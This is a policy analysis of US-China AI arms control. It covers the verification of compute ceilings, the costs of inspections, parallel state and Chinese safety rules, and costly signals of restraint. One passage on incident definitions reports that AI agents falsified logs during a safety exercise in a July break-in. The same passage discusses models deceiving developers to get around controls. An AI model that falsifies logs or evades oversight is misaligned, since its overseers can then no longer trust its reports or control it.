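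In an example with invented numbers, the whole dispute is worth 10. A race would leave the watching state with 6 and the would-be cheater with 2, while a successful secret build-up would give the cheater 9, so S is 2 and G is 7. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost of 0.1 per round, the watching state must detect cheating 22 per cent of the time if a build-up has a 10 per cent chance of success each round. That rises to 56 per cent if the chance of success is 20 per cent, and to 99 per cent if it is 30 per cent. If a technology lets a cheater succeed quickly, the watching state therefore needs almost perfect surveillance.

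Inspectors could show each side whether the other is complying. Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only that. But inspectors also learn other things, and a state that opens up enough to prove its compliance may expose weaknesses that its rival would rather exploit. No deal is possible when any access that reveals enough to one side is unsafe for the other.

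Saddam had given up his weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the weapons also ran his personal security, and Washington was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as evidence of guilt. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspection of land and air forces partly because it did not want France to find out how low its military stores were.

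The trade-off can change, as it did in the 1980s talks on intermediate-range missiles. Washington first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" and then realised that it could not accept them itself. It later proposed access to only one missile factory, where a sensor could identify a banned missile on its way out without revealing how the permitted ones worked. The final treaty allowed intrusive inspections, but not anywhere at any time.

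*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) stresses that politics also decides how much proof is enough. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven, but no seismologist had derived either number. The treaty that followed did not cover underground tests, which needed inspectors most.

### Is the trade-off worse for AI?

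Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies and found that states almost never managed to limit those that were both hard to tell from civilian versions and widely used across the armed forces and the economy. They put AI in this "dead zone", alongside drones and cyber weapons. This classification fits AI software better than the hardware, since a large data centre is much easier to recognise than code.

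Inspecting AI carries a risk that inspecting missiles did not, because a spy with access to a laboratory's servers could copy the model itself. Daley also warns that a rival could combine dull-looking reports on chip use with satellite images and hiring data to work out a laboratory's schedule, and could store the reports until it had better AI to analyse them. The inspected government would then offer less data, which would leave the other government with more doubt and lead it to ask for more access.

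The trade-off may be milder. Most of the data centres belong to companies, and many of their locations are already public, so confirming that they exist gives away little. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to do less harm in countries with a free press and civilian-owned sites, which suggests that the United States has less to lose than China. Engineers are also developing chips that could prove cryptographically how much computing they had done without revealing the work. Researchers have measured and reduced the leakage from such checks in six limited tasks, but Daley says that whether this would hold up against a hostile state is conjecture.

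The trade-off looks fairly mild for counting buildings and chips, but severe for checking what the chips compute. Even a count could still embarrass Beijing, because registering every chip in China would mean declaring the smuggled ones, and Washington could use the list to find out who had sold them.

### Where observation ends and agreement has to begin

How well a government can check compliance with a compute ceiling on its own depends on how high the ceiling is. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a halt to the development of superintelligence, would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. A thousand H100s running at half their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach that ceiling in 23 days, in a building that could look like a supermarket from above. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare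 set the ceiling at 10²⁷. The same thousand chips would need more than 60 years to reach it, and 100,000 chips would need almost eight months.

Satellites and chip counts could therefore give each government fair confidence that the other was not exceeding the higher ceiling of 10²⁷ at a small hidden site, at least until better algorithms made that ceiling too generous. But they could not rule out a large, carefully hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that a state might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding the upper end of that range would be difficult.

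Known sites are an even bigger problem than hidden ones, because the big American laboratories and some of their Chinese rivals could run a forbidden training job in buildings that have already been photographed. Koopmanschap and Barten think enforcement would fail first at hidden sites, but they assume that inspectors are already watching the known ones, and there are no such inspectors without an agreement between the two governments.

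This leaves only a few limits that each side could verify by its own observation. One is a limit on building very large data centres, which would be the closest AI equivalent to the naval treaties but would also block much ordinary business. Another is a limit on releasing certain models, since a public release is visible by definition. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, states should try to limit behaviour instead of capabilities. However, a rival can then respond only after the damage is done, which is particularly bad for an open-weight model because nobody can recall it.

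The stricter proposals need cooperation from the other government that spies and satellites cannot replace. Scher and colleagues propose that any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents be kept in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Analysts can reliably find only sites at least about 600 times that size. The proposal would also restrict research and check compliance partly by interviewing researchers, which requires the other government to let them talk.

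A chip register is less intrusive, and a government could build part of one on its own. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them, so Washington and its allies could track most new chips from the factory. They would still miss the chips China makes for itself, and a register of chips already in use would need Beijing to declare them.

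Daley's own proposal is less restrictive than a ceiling. Each country would declare large training runs in advance, and a joint technical body would compare the declarations with tamper-evident records from the data centres. This would let both countries keep developing AI while making it hard for either to surprise the other. He admits that a government that expects a lead in AI to be decisive would have no reason to give its rival advance notice.

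Experts could test AI monitoring methods before their governments agree to anything. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear tests, and negotiators later used its work in the 1996 treaty banning them. Daley suggests starting with parallel national or unofficial trials of what AI monitoring can detect and what it reveals. These would run in much shorter cycles, because AI changes too quickly for a twenty-year effort.

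## Similar AI rules in two countries without an agreement

The United States and China can each regulate their own AI laboratories, for their own reasons, without an agreement. If their rules turned out alike, developers in both countries would work under similar limits. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls a version of this "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. He expects each country to reduce the risks because it considers that essential to its own security, whatever the other does.

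Two countries can keep similar AI rules without trusting each other if each adopted them for domestic reasons. A country that tests its models because it fears an accident at home has no reason to stop if its rival breaks its own rules, or is wrongly suspected of doing so.

But each country will adopt only the rules that serve its own interest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety rule places a burden of 3 on the country that adopts it and prevents 2 in accident damage at home and 2 abroad. Neither country will adopt it alone, because the burden exceeds the benefit at home. If both adopted it, each would bear a burden of 3 and gain 4, but each would do better still if only the other adopted it, so they again face a prisoner's dilemma. If the burden were 1, each country would benefit from adopting the rule whatever the other did. Parallel regulation can therefore produce rules whose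 domestic benefit exceeds their burden, but more burdensome rules still need a bargain.

### How the rules could come to match

Regulators in both countries can read the same research. Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think-tank, told The Economist that if they share "a similar ground truth", both may respond reasonably without coordinating (*AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma*, 2026).

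The two countries' official lists of AI dangers already overlap. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers catastrophes in which a model gives expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, also covers cyber misuse, the same four kinds of weapon and loss of control, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

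American state lawmakers also copy one another. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. Illinois became the third state to use "the same core regulatory template", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Copying between the United States and China is harder to document. Sheehan says China's AI policy experts readily adapt good American ideas, and he would like Americans to learn from China's regulatory machinery. He does not name a rule that either country took from the other, though.

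Common technical standards are a slower way to arrive at similar rules. SB 53 makes large developers explain how they incorporate international standards, and American and Chinese engineers already draft such standards together in a committee called ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. But a standard for measuring a danger does not oblige anyone to take the measurement or act on the result. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, is therefore too optimistic in arguing that companies cannot avoid a measurement standard the way exporters avoided tariffs by rerouting goods.

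A rival's rules can also weaken an argument against regulation at home. Bessent argued against a pause because the Chinese would not pause, so a Chinese rule that visibly bound Chinese laboratories would make a similar American rule harder to dismiss. Sheehan adds that China has built the world's most extensive AI regulations over four years without dramatically slowing innovation. This is useful evidence for rules that place little burden on developers, but weak evidence about rules meant to slow development. Conversely, American companies that dislike regulation can point to the documents released with DeepSeek's v4 model in April 2026, which left out safeguards common at American laboratories.

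The state laws may apply directly to Chinese companies. They cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But their thresholds may exempt many Chinese models. SB 53's threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, about 25 times the estimated number used for DeepSeek-R1.

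### What the two sets of rules require

California counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds, and their laws take effect on 1 January 2027. In September 2026 California also enacted SB 813, which sets up a system of independent verifiers.

The US federal government relies on voluntary measures. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), deals mainly with the cyber capabilities of new models. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force.

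China's binding rules are older and broader. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, runs a registration system for generative AI services. Companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and separate rules have governed chatbots that imitate people since July 2026. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has one general article on AI, which promises support for research and better risk monitoring. The Governance Framework, which is guidance rather than law, was published in a newer edition in September 2026.

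| | American states | US federal measures | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers publish summaries of their own assessments | Voluntary government access, up to 30 days | Security assessment and registration for public services |
| Dangerous-capability thresholds | Each developer sets its own | Classified, cyber only | Risk grades, in guidance |
| Incident reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois, 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | None in the June order | General duty to report network security incidents |
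| Audits | Compulsory in Illinois from 2028 | Outside auditor under the voluntary accord | Assessment goes to the regulator |
| Largest fine | $1 million in California, $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | None | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the worst network security failures |

**Testing.** Of these governments, only China's routinely requires a regulator's clearance before release. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they don't cover a model that a company uses only in-house. Sheehan says that China's early regulations were meant to stop AI from disrupting existing controls on information, and the CAC's director is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department. A model that passes a test for forbidden political content could still help someone make a pathogen.

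California's law, by contrast, is aimed at catastrophe, but a developer needs no permission to release a model. It only has to publish a report by the day of release that summarises its own risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. New York goes a little further and forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts but, unlike Chinese registration, need not describe the model.

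The June order invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Later that month, the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market. This shows that it can stop a release, but it acted under trade law rather than a safety rule that Beijing could compare with its own.

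SB 53 and the RAISE Act let each developer define which capabilities count as dangerous. Thresholds may therefore differ between developers, and there is no single American threshold for China to match. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered", using a classified benchmark of cyber skills. That decision does not consider biological weapons or loss of control. China's framework grades risks, but Asia Society finds that China still has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier models.

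New York's period for reporting an incident starts when a developer has reason to believe that one has occurred, and California's starts when the developer discovers one. Illinois requires developers to report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

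California and New York define an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. July's break-in at Hugging Face would probably qualify only under another heading, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. That heading excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. The agents falsified logs during a safety exercise, so lawyers could argue the case either way. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to report security incidents, but it was written for hacked networks and might not cover a model that misled its own developer.

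Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires independent audits, which start in 2028 and take place every year. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the auditor checks compliance with the part of the law on developers' safety frameworks. Since each developer writes its own framework, a weak one could pass. California's SB 813 gives the state until 2028 to draw up criteria for approving verifiers. Verifiers may take payment from the companies they assess as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. But under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to use one. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed a companion bill on the same day, creating a public register of AI auditors.

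California's maximum fine is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The first version of New York's law allowed fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for later violations, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final text cut these to $1 million and $3 million. China's top fine is in the same range, but its regulators can also suspend a service, which a company that depends on the Chinese market would fear much more.

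### Neither side's rules depend on the other's

Parallel rules are not a tacit bargain, because neither side's restraint depends on its rival's (the second of the three questions asked earlier). SB 53's findings cover innovation in California, public trust and the danger of catastrophe. They do not mention China, and nothing in the law would suspend it if Beijing relaxed its own rules.

California's politicians were reacting to federal inaction. Governor Gavin Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said that California was taking the lead because the federal government was "unable or unwilling" to, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.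 The Chinese Communist Party would want to control what chatbots say even if there were no American AI laws.

The June order comes closest to linking the two countries' rules, since its stated purposes include "global AI dominance". But the order uses rivalry as a reason to keep the rules light, and no American official has offered to tighten them if China does the same.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say this independence is an advantage. They cite the November 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They say the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, and that each would have kept the policy anyway. This is plausible for a rule that neither has much reason to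 break, but they offer no evidence from inside either government.

However, this kind of restraint does nothing to deter a rival from cheating. If California repealed SB 53, it would break no promise to Beijing, which would have no grounds to protest on that basis and no reason to retaliate. A repeal would at least be public, unlike a secret training run, but it would be much harder to tell from abroad if a regulator quietly stopped enforcing its rules.

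### Could parallel rules grow into coordination?

Sheehan wants the two governments to share information about emerging threats and about ways of testing for dangerous capabilities, such as finding new pathogens or evading human control. Some exchanges would help a rival build the capability as well as test for it, so he proposes weighing the safety benefit against the gain in capability. Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. He does not expect Chinese officials' assurances to be worth much by themselves. But detailed discussion often reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk and built anything to deal with it, which helps a government judge what its rival is likely to do.

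Similar rules could matter for tacit restraint even without a bargain. In the models discussed earlier, two governments may race only because each expects the other to. Sheehan makes the same point about safety, arguing that leaders who know nothing of a rival's testing will assume it is cutting every corner. Similar rules in both countries, with some evidence that regulators enforce them, would give each government a reason to expect the other to be careful.

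The Economist's article describes possible next steps. After dialogue, the two countries could adopt common measures of dangerous behaviour without sharing their results. A more ambitious agreement would include sharing the results and would probably need inspections. Once both sides used the same measures, they could state a limit such as "no release above this score", and each could name a breach by the other. Rules that began independently might then become a norm. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University says sharing would be difficult because data for monitoring safety is hard to separate from data useful for development.

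Opinions differ on how much the talks should aim for. MacCarthy and Schonander would rule out any deal in which one side adopts a test because the other does, and they say the talks should not aim at shared norms. They accept that red lines might come later, after a long period of building confidence. Chris McGuire wants the talks to lead to agreements that constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's, while Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus.

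He also insists that Washington should walk away if China offers safety measures only in return for chips, because safety work done as a half-hearted concession won't succeed. This is persuasive for testing, since an official who doesn't care about the result can run a careless test and an outsider will struggle to tell. It is less persuasive for limits on things a rival can count, such as SALT II's ceilings, which could benefit the Americans even if the Soviet Union didn't believe in them.

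A more practical obstacle is what Asia Society calls the "expertise-authority gap". In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knows the most about testing frontier models, but it can't block a release and its agreements with laboratories are voluntary. The nearest Chinese equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutions and does not test models itself. When the two governments first held talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats. People familiar with the meeting told The Economist that the Chinese refused to discuss safety until the United States lifted its chip controls. The talks did not continue under the next American president.

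Mutual awareness has declined in one respect. In June 2026, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its model evaluations while the government implemented the new order. Developers must still publish their frameworks under SB 53, but California keeps incident reports and assessments of internal use confidential. Chinese officials can therefore learn much more about what American companies promise to do than about what goes wrong.

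### Why similar rules may restrain very little

None of these rules limits how capable a model may be, so both countries could fully enforce them and still develop more capable models as fast as they can. SB 53 requires a large developer to assess the risks of its models, including those it uses only internally, and to send the state a summary, usually every three months. If the assessment is alarming, the law leaves the response to the developer's own framework. Chinese registration can keep a service from the public but doesn't stop a laboratory from training the model behind it.

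Similar rules still have some value, since companies that test more carefully are less likely to cause an accident that affects other countries. But careful testing does little to stop one side from gaining a decisive lead.

China's aims may converge with America's more than its early regulations suggest. Sheehan says that regulators have since used the tools they built for content control for other purposes, including emerging safeguards for AI agents. The CAC can already require tests through its registration system, so it could ask for evidence about biological weapons without a new law like California's. So far, the published rules don't show that it has asked for this. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, suspects that Chinese statements of concern about AI safety are performative and meant to embarrass the Americans.

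The federal government could block or replace the American state rules. Shortly before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, the White House ordered action against state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband money. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Congress could replace the state laws with something stronger or weaker, and a House bill drafted in July 2026, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would create federal oversight of frontier AI. Even the June order, which requires nothing of developers, was in doubt for a time. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed an almost identical draft in late May.

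Observers read conditions into CCTV's September post, including proof that any rules would also bind American companies. The rules that bind those companies now come from three states, and the White House has been trying to weaken such laws. A Chinese official therefore has good reason to doubt that the rules will last two years, or that they reflect any American decision to hold back.

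## Costly and cheap signals of AI restraint

A government that is holding back usually wants its rival to know, because a rival that doubts its restraint may race anyway. Saying so is not enough, since a government that planned to race in secret, or to wait until it was strong enough to dominate its rival, would say the same thing.

A statement of restraint is a cheap signal if it costs the same whether or not the speaker means it. A costly signal is an act or statement that would be expensive for a state to make, or to break, if it did not mean it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2021) explains that paying the cost distinguishes an honest government from a bluffer if the bluffer is unlikely to pay it.

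### Four ways to pay

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguished two kinds of costly signal, tying hands and sinking costs. Quek identified two more by asking when a state incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on its later actions.

- Tying hands: the state pays later, and only if it breaks its word. A president could promise on television that the United States will train no model above a certain size. If one came to light, he would face anger at home and abroad.
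- Sunk costs: the state pays at once, whatever it does later. A government could order a laboratory to abandon a half-finished training run, which wastes the computing even if another run starts next year.
- Instalment costs: the state commits itself to paying later, whatever it does. A government could admit foreign inspectors to its largest data centres for ten years and put up with the disruption for as long as they stayed.
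- Reducible costs: the state pays at once but can recover some of the cost by keeping its word. A country that builds bomb shelters spends money now and loses fewer people if it fights, so its threat to fight is easier to believe. For restraint on AI, a government could deposit chips in a neutral country and get them back if it kept its promise.

Real signals usually combine these types of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad, which signals that Washington means to defend the host country. Building the base is a sunk cost and running it is an instalment cost. By his rough estimate, keeping 20 warheads at one NATO base costs about $260 million a year, while fitting out the host airbases cost $384 million in all. A data centre that foreigners could monitor would also have both sunk and instalment costs. It would tie its owner's hands as well, because the monitors would catch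 a forbidden training run there.

In Fearon's model, leaders can send a signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, though this makes war more likely. Slantchev (2005) replies in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilising an army does both, since it costs money and improves the odds of winning, and that bluffing is then possible.

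In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of cost made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. A modest gesture by a government or laboratory may therefore add little credibility unless it involves some sort of deposit. Most of Quek's examples are threats to fight, though, and promises of restraint may work differently.

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applied these ideas to AI policy. One example was Anthropic's delay in releasing its Claude chatbot until another company put out a similar product, which the brief counted as an instalment cost that showed a willingness to avoid cutting corners. It also warned that signals from companies and governments can reinforce or contradict each other, and that officials may misread them. It recommended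 rehearsing such signals with rivals in table-top exercises, in which officials act out a crisis.

### A promise from a much stronger state

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the four kinds to a hard case. They suppose that AI might give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, and ask how it could convince its rivals beforehand that it would not use the advantage to threaten their survival. They mean only this by restraint, so an American government could keep such a promise while building AI as fast as it liked. The promise would serve America's own interests, because a rival that feared for its survival might start a war to stop the United States from gaining the advantage. Patell and Guest argue that the promise deserves to be weighed against other ways of avoiding such a war, without claiming that it is the best.

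They see two main difficulties. The power shift problem is that a cost that matters to a state now may not matter once AI has made it far stronger. Trade sanctions, for instance, frighten a country that needs its trading partners, but may not frighten one that no longer does. The type shift problem is that intentions change when new leaders take office, and current leaders may also want different things once they can get them.

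Some invented numbers illustrate their model. Each side would lose 3 in a war. An aggressive America would gain 10 by dominating its rival, which would lose 8, while a restrained America would gain nothing from doing so. The rival does best to attack first if it thinks the chance that America is aggressive is above 37.5 per cent, because it then expects to lose more than 3 by waiting.

Suppose America tried to reassure its rival by sinking costs. A restrained America would pay up to 3, the cost of a war to it. An aggressive America would pay up to 13, because it would avoid the war and also gain 10. An aggressive America would therefore pay any amount that a restrained one would, so the rival would learn nothing from the payment. Paying in instalments fails for the same reason.

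A real slowdown in AI development might avoid this problem. An aggressive government would lose part of the lead it hoped to exploit, while a restrained government would mind that loss less. Patell and Guest leave slowdowns out of their definition and do not examine this possibility. But the rival would have to see that the slowdown was real, and nobody outside a data centre can tell what its chips are computing.

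Tying hands can work if the penalty for breaking the promise is large enough. If an aggressive American government would gain 10 by breaking its promise, a penalty of 12 would lead it to keep the promise, and the rival would not need to know which kind of government it faced. With a penalty of 4, an aggressive government would break the promise and come out 6 ahead. A power shift could make the penalty too small, because a penalty of 12 today might amount to only 4 once the country is far richer and stronger. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it.

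The type shift problem can undo even a promise that everyone believes today. A rival might trust the present American government completely but think each later one has a one in five chance of being aggressive. The chance of at least one aggressive government would then be 36 per cent over the next two, just short of the level at which the rival attacks, and 49 per cent over the next three.

Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising, because the amount at stake can in principle be raised until it outweighs the gain from domination. They suggest that the United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. This arrangement needs no date for returning the deposit, after which the United States could safely cheat. But the deposit might be small compared with the wealth that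 powerful AI created, and a state strong enough to dominate its rivals might also be strong enough to take its chips back. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to such an arrangement today.

Proposed nearer-term measures include putting respect for other countries' sovereignty into the written specifications that developers train their models to follow, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more say over the use of force. The last would need careful drafting to cover AI weapons. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress on combat operations involving members of the armed forces for more than a week, but an attack by AI weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Some signals could also backfire. For example, new rules for AI weapons might lead Beijing to think that Washington already had such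 weapons.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is unsure of the danger, which is surely the realistic case, because a signal that falls well short of proof can then prevent a war. Suppose that in the example the rival sees a 90 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80 per cent chance that America will get it, and a 60 per cent chance that America would then use it. Its expected loss from waiting is about 3.5, so it attacks. A signal that cut the last figure to 50 per cent would reduce the loss to about 2.9, and the rival would wait.

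### Signals since 2024

The table below lists the main signals that the two governments and the American laboratories have sent. The last column is partly guesswork, since governments rarely explain how they interpret each other's signals.

| Act | Cost to an insincere sender | Likely reading abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Close to none, since neither can inspect the other's launch systems | Believable, because neither gains much by breaking it |
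| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026 | The act itself breaks a promise, at some cost to its reputation | American company pledges give way to competition |
| Anthropic withholds its Mythos model, April 2026 | Lost sales | Exclusion as much as caution |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training, summer 2026 | A few weeks' work | Companies cleaning up after accidents |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls for slower development, September 2026 | Little for the call, more for the outside evaluators he promised | An attempt to preserve an American lead |
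| Xi calls for human control of AI, September and November 2026 | None, and a slower race would suit the side that is behind | Real concern, or a trick |
| Trump vows not to "stifle" AI, September and November 2026 | Reversing it would anger investors and supporters | No American limits soon |
| Trump and Xi reach an understanding on military decisions, November 2026 | None while nobody writes it down | Goodwill between two leaders |

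The 2024 nuclear statement was a cheap signal, but a costly one may not have been necessary. If MacCarthy and Schonander are right that each government would have kept the policy anyway, neither has much incentive to break it.

The understanding of November 2026 is harder to judge because nobody has settled its terms. Bessent gave three versions in one interview, which Frudd quotes. In the first, humans must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, AI must not act autonomously in "major military actions". In the third, nobody should launch a major operation without human involvement. The first would cover a drone choosing a target, while the third would let software run the whole operation once a person had started it.

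The Chinese account of the same meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked that AI always remain under human control but does not mention military decisions. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. Beijing has not publicly committed itself to the understanding, and Washington has done so only through a Treasury secretary's remarks on television.

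Other American signals suggest less restraint. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' use of AI and drones. This would not breach the understanding, but a Chinese general would probably give it more weight than an interview, because a new command costs money. China has similar ambitions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think-tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He worries that commanders under pressure will come to rely on the machine's advice unless the two sides define which decisions people must make.

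A law would be a more costly signal, because a president who wanted to break the promise would have to persuade Congress to change the law or openly defy it. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgement in the American armed forces, but Congress has passed neither.

### Companies as signallers

The laboratories have given up more than the governments have, but Beijing probably does not count this as American restraint. In April Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because the model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and shared it with organisations that could use it to repair their own systems. The group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. MacCarthy and Schonander note that none was Chinese, and that Amodei refused a Chinese think-tank's request for access. Withholding the model cost Anthropic money, which makes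 its caution believable. But from Beijing's perspective, it also meant that a rival country's companies had a powerful tool for attack and defence and China's did not.

Anthropic had also made the clearest public pledge to stop. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The old pledge was a clear example of tying hands, but the company proved able to bear the consequences of breaking it. Under the new condition, Anthropic becomes less likely to pause as Chinese laboratories get closer.

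The pauses after the July break-in at Hugging Face were real but short. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped part of its training for two weeks. Companies had good reasons to pause, since a developer that cannot control its agents risks lawsuits and lost customers. A Chinese official could believe the pauses were sincere and still learn nothing about whether American laboratories would hold back when nothing had gone wrong.

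Amodei's appeal in September combined a cheap signal with a costlier one. According to the news agency ANI, he called for industry coordination and global cooperation, and he unilaterally committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. The evaluators are an instalment cost, which Anthropic bears for as long as they stay. But the same essay warned about Chinese power, and the Chinese foreign ministry's complaint about fear-mongering suggests that Beijing paid more attention to that warning.

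Beijing may also not separate companies from the state as Americans do. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power. On that view, an American company's restraint ought to reassure Beijing, but the American president's public statements count too. In September, according to the Associated Press, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI while leading executives were urging caution. He repeated this position at the November summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Imbrie and colleagues described this kind of contradiction between public and private signals. A reader in Beijing would sensibly believe the president, because he can overrule the companies.

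Even so, Trump said "we have to be careful", though he called the technology "almost completely good", and he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. These remarks are also cheap signals, and they matter mainly because he could point to them if he changed his mind.

### How Chinese observers read the signals

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race leads policymakers to see even defensive or precautionary steps as offensive. The Mythos case fits this well. Xiao adds that an AI system's failure can look like a deliberate act, and that AI leaves officials little time to find out which it was. Xiao proposes a series of small steps, such as technical exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises on accidents, and work on a common vocabulary. CSET made similar recommendations in 2023. These steps would not reveal much about either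 side's intentions, but they could make later signals easier to interpret.

Some Chinese scholars are looking for signs that American intentions will last. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen just after the Republicans suffered setbacks in the midterm elections. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University concluded from the meeting that the change in American politics had not altered Trump's basic approach to China, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In the same article, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing wanted concrete American steps to undo the harm from Washington's new chip rules, issued three days earlier. Global Times is a state newspaper, so its choice of experts is better evidence of the official line than of private debate.

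Trump described the type shift problem, probably without meaning to, when he told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The same report says that Beijing blames the latest chip rules on divisions within his administration, and so has good reason to stay close to him. Trump's personal assurance may be worth something to Xi until January 2029, but it cannot bind the next president, and it apparently does not always bind Trump's own departments.

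### Are Beijing's offers a trick?

Xi has repeatedly called for human control of AI. According to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026), he told Trump at the White House in September that their countries, as the largest AI powers, had a responsibility to ensure it. He said much the same in Shenzhen. China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by a hawkish American think-tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) say that Beijing wants international controls on AI for two reasons. They say it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts will enforce the rules on American companies while the Communist Party prevents enforcement in China. They also say it knows it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else down while it speeds up.

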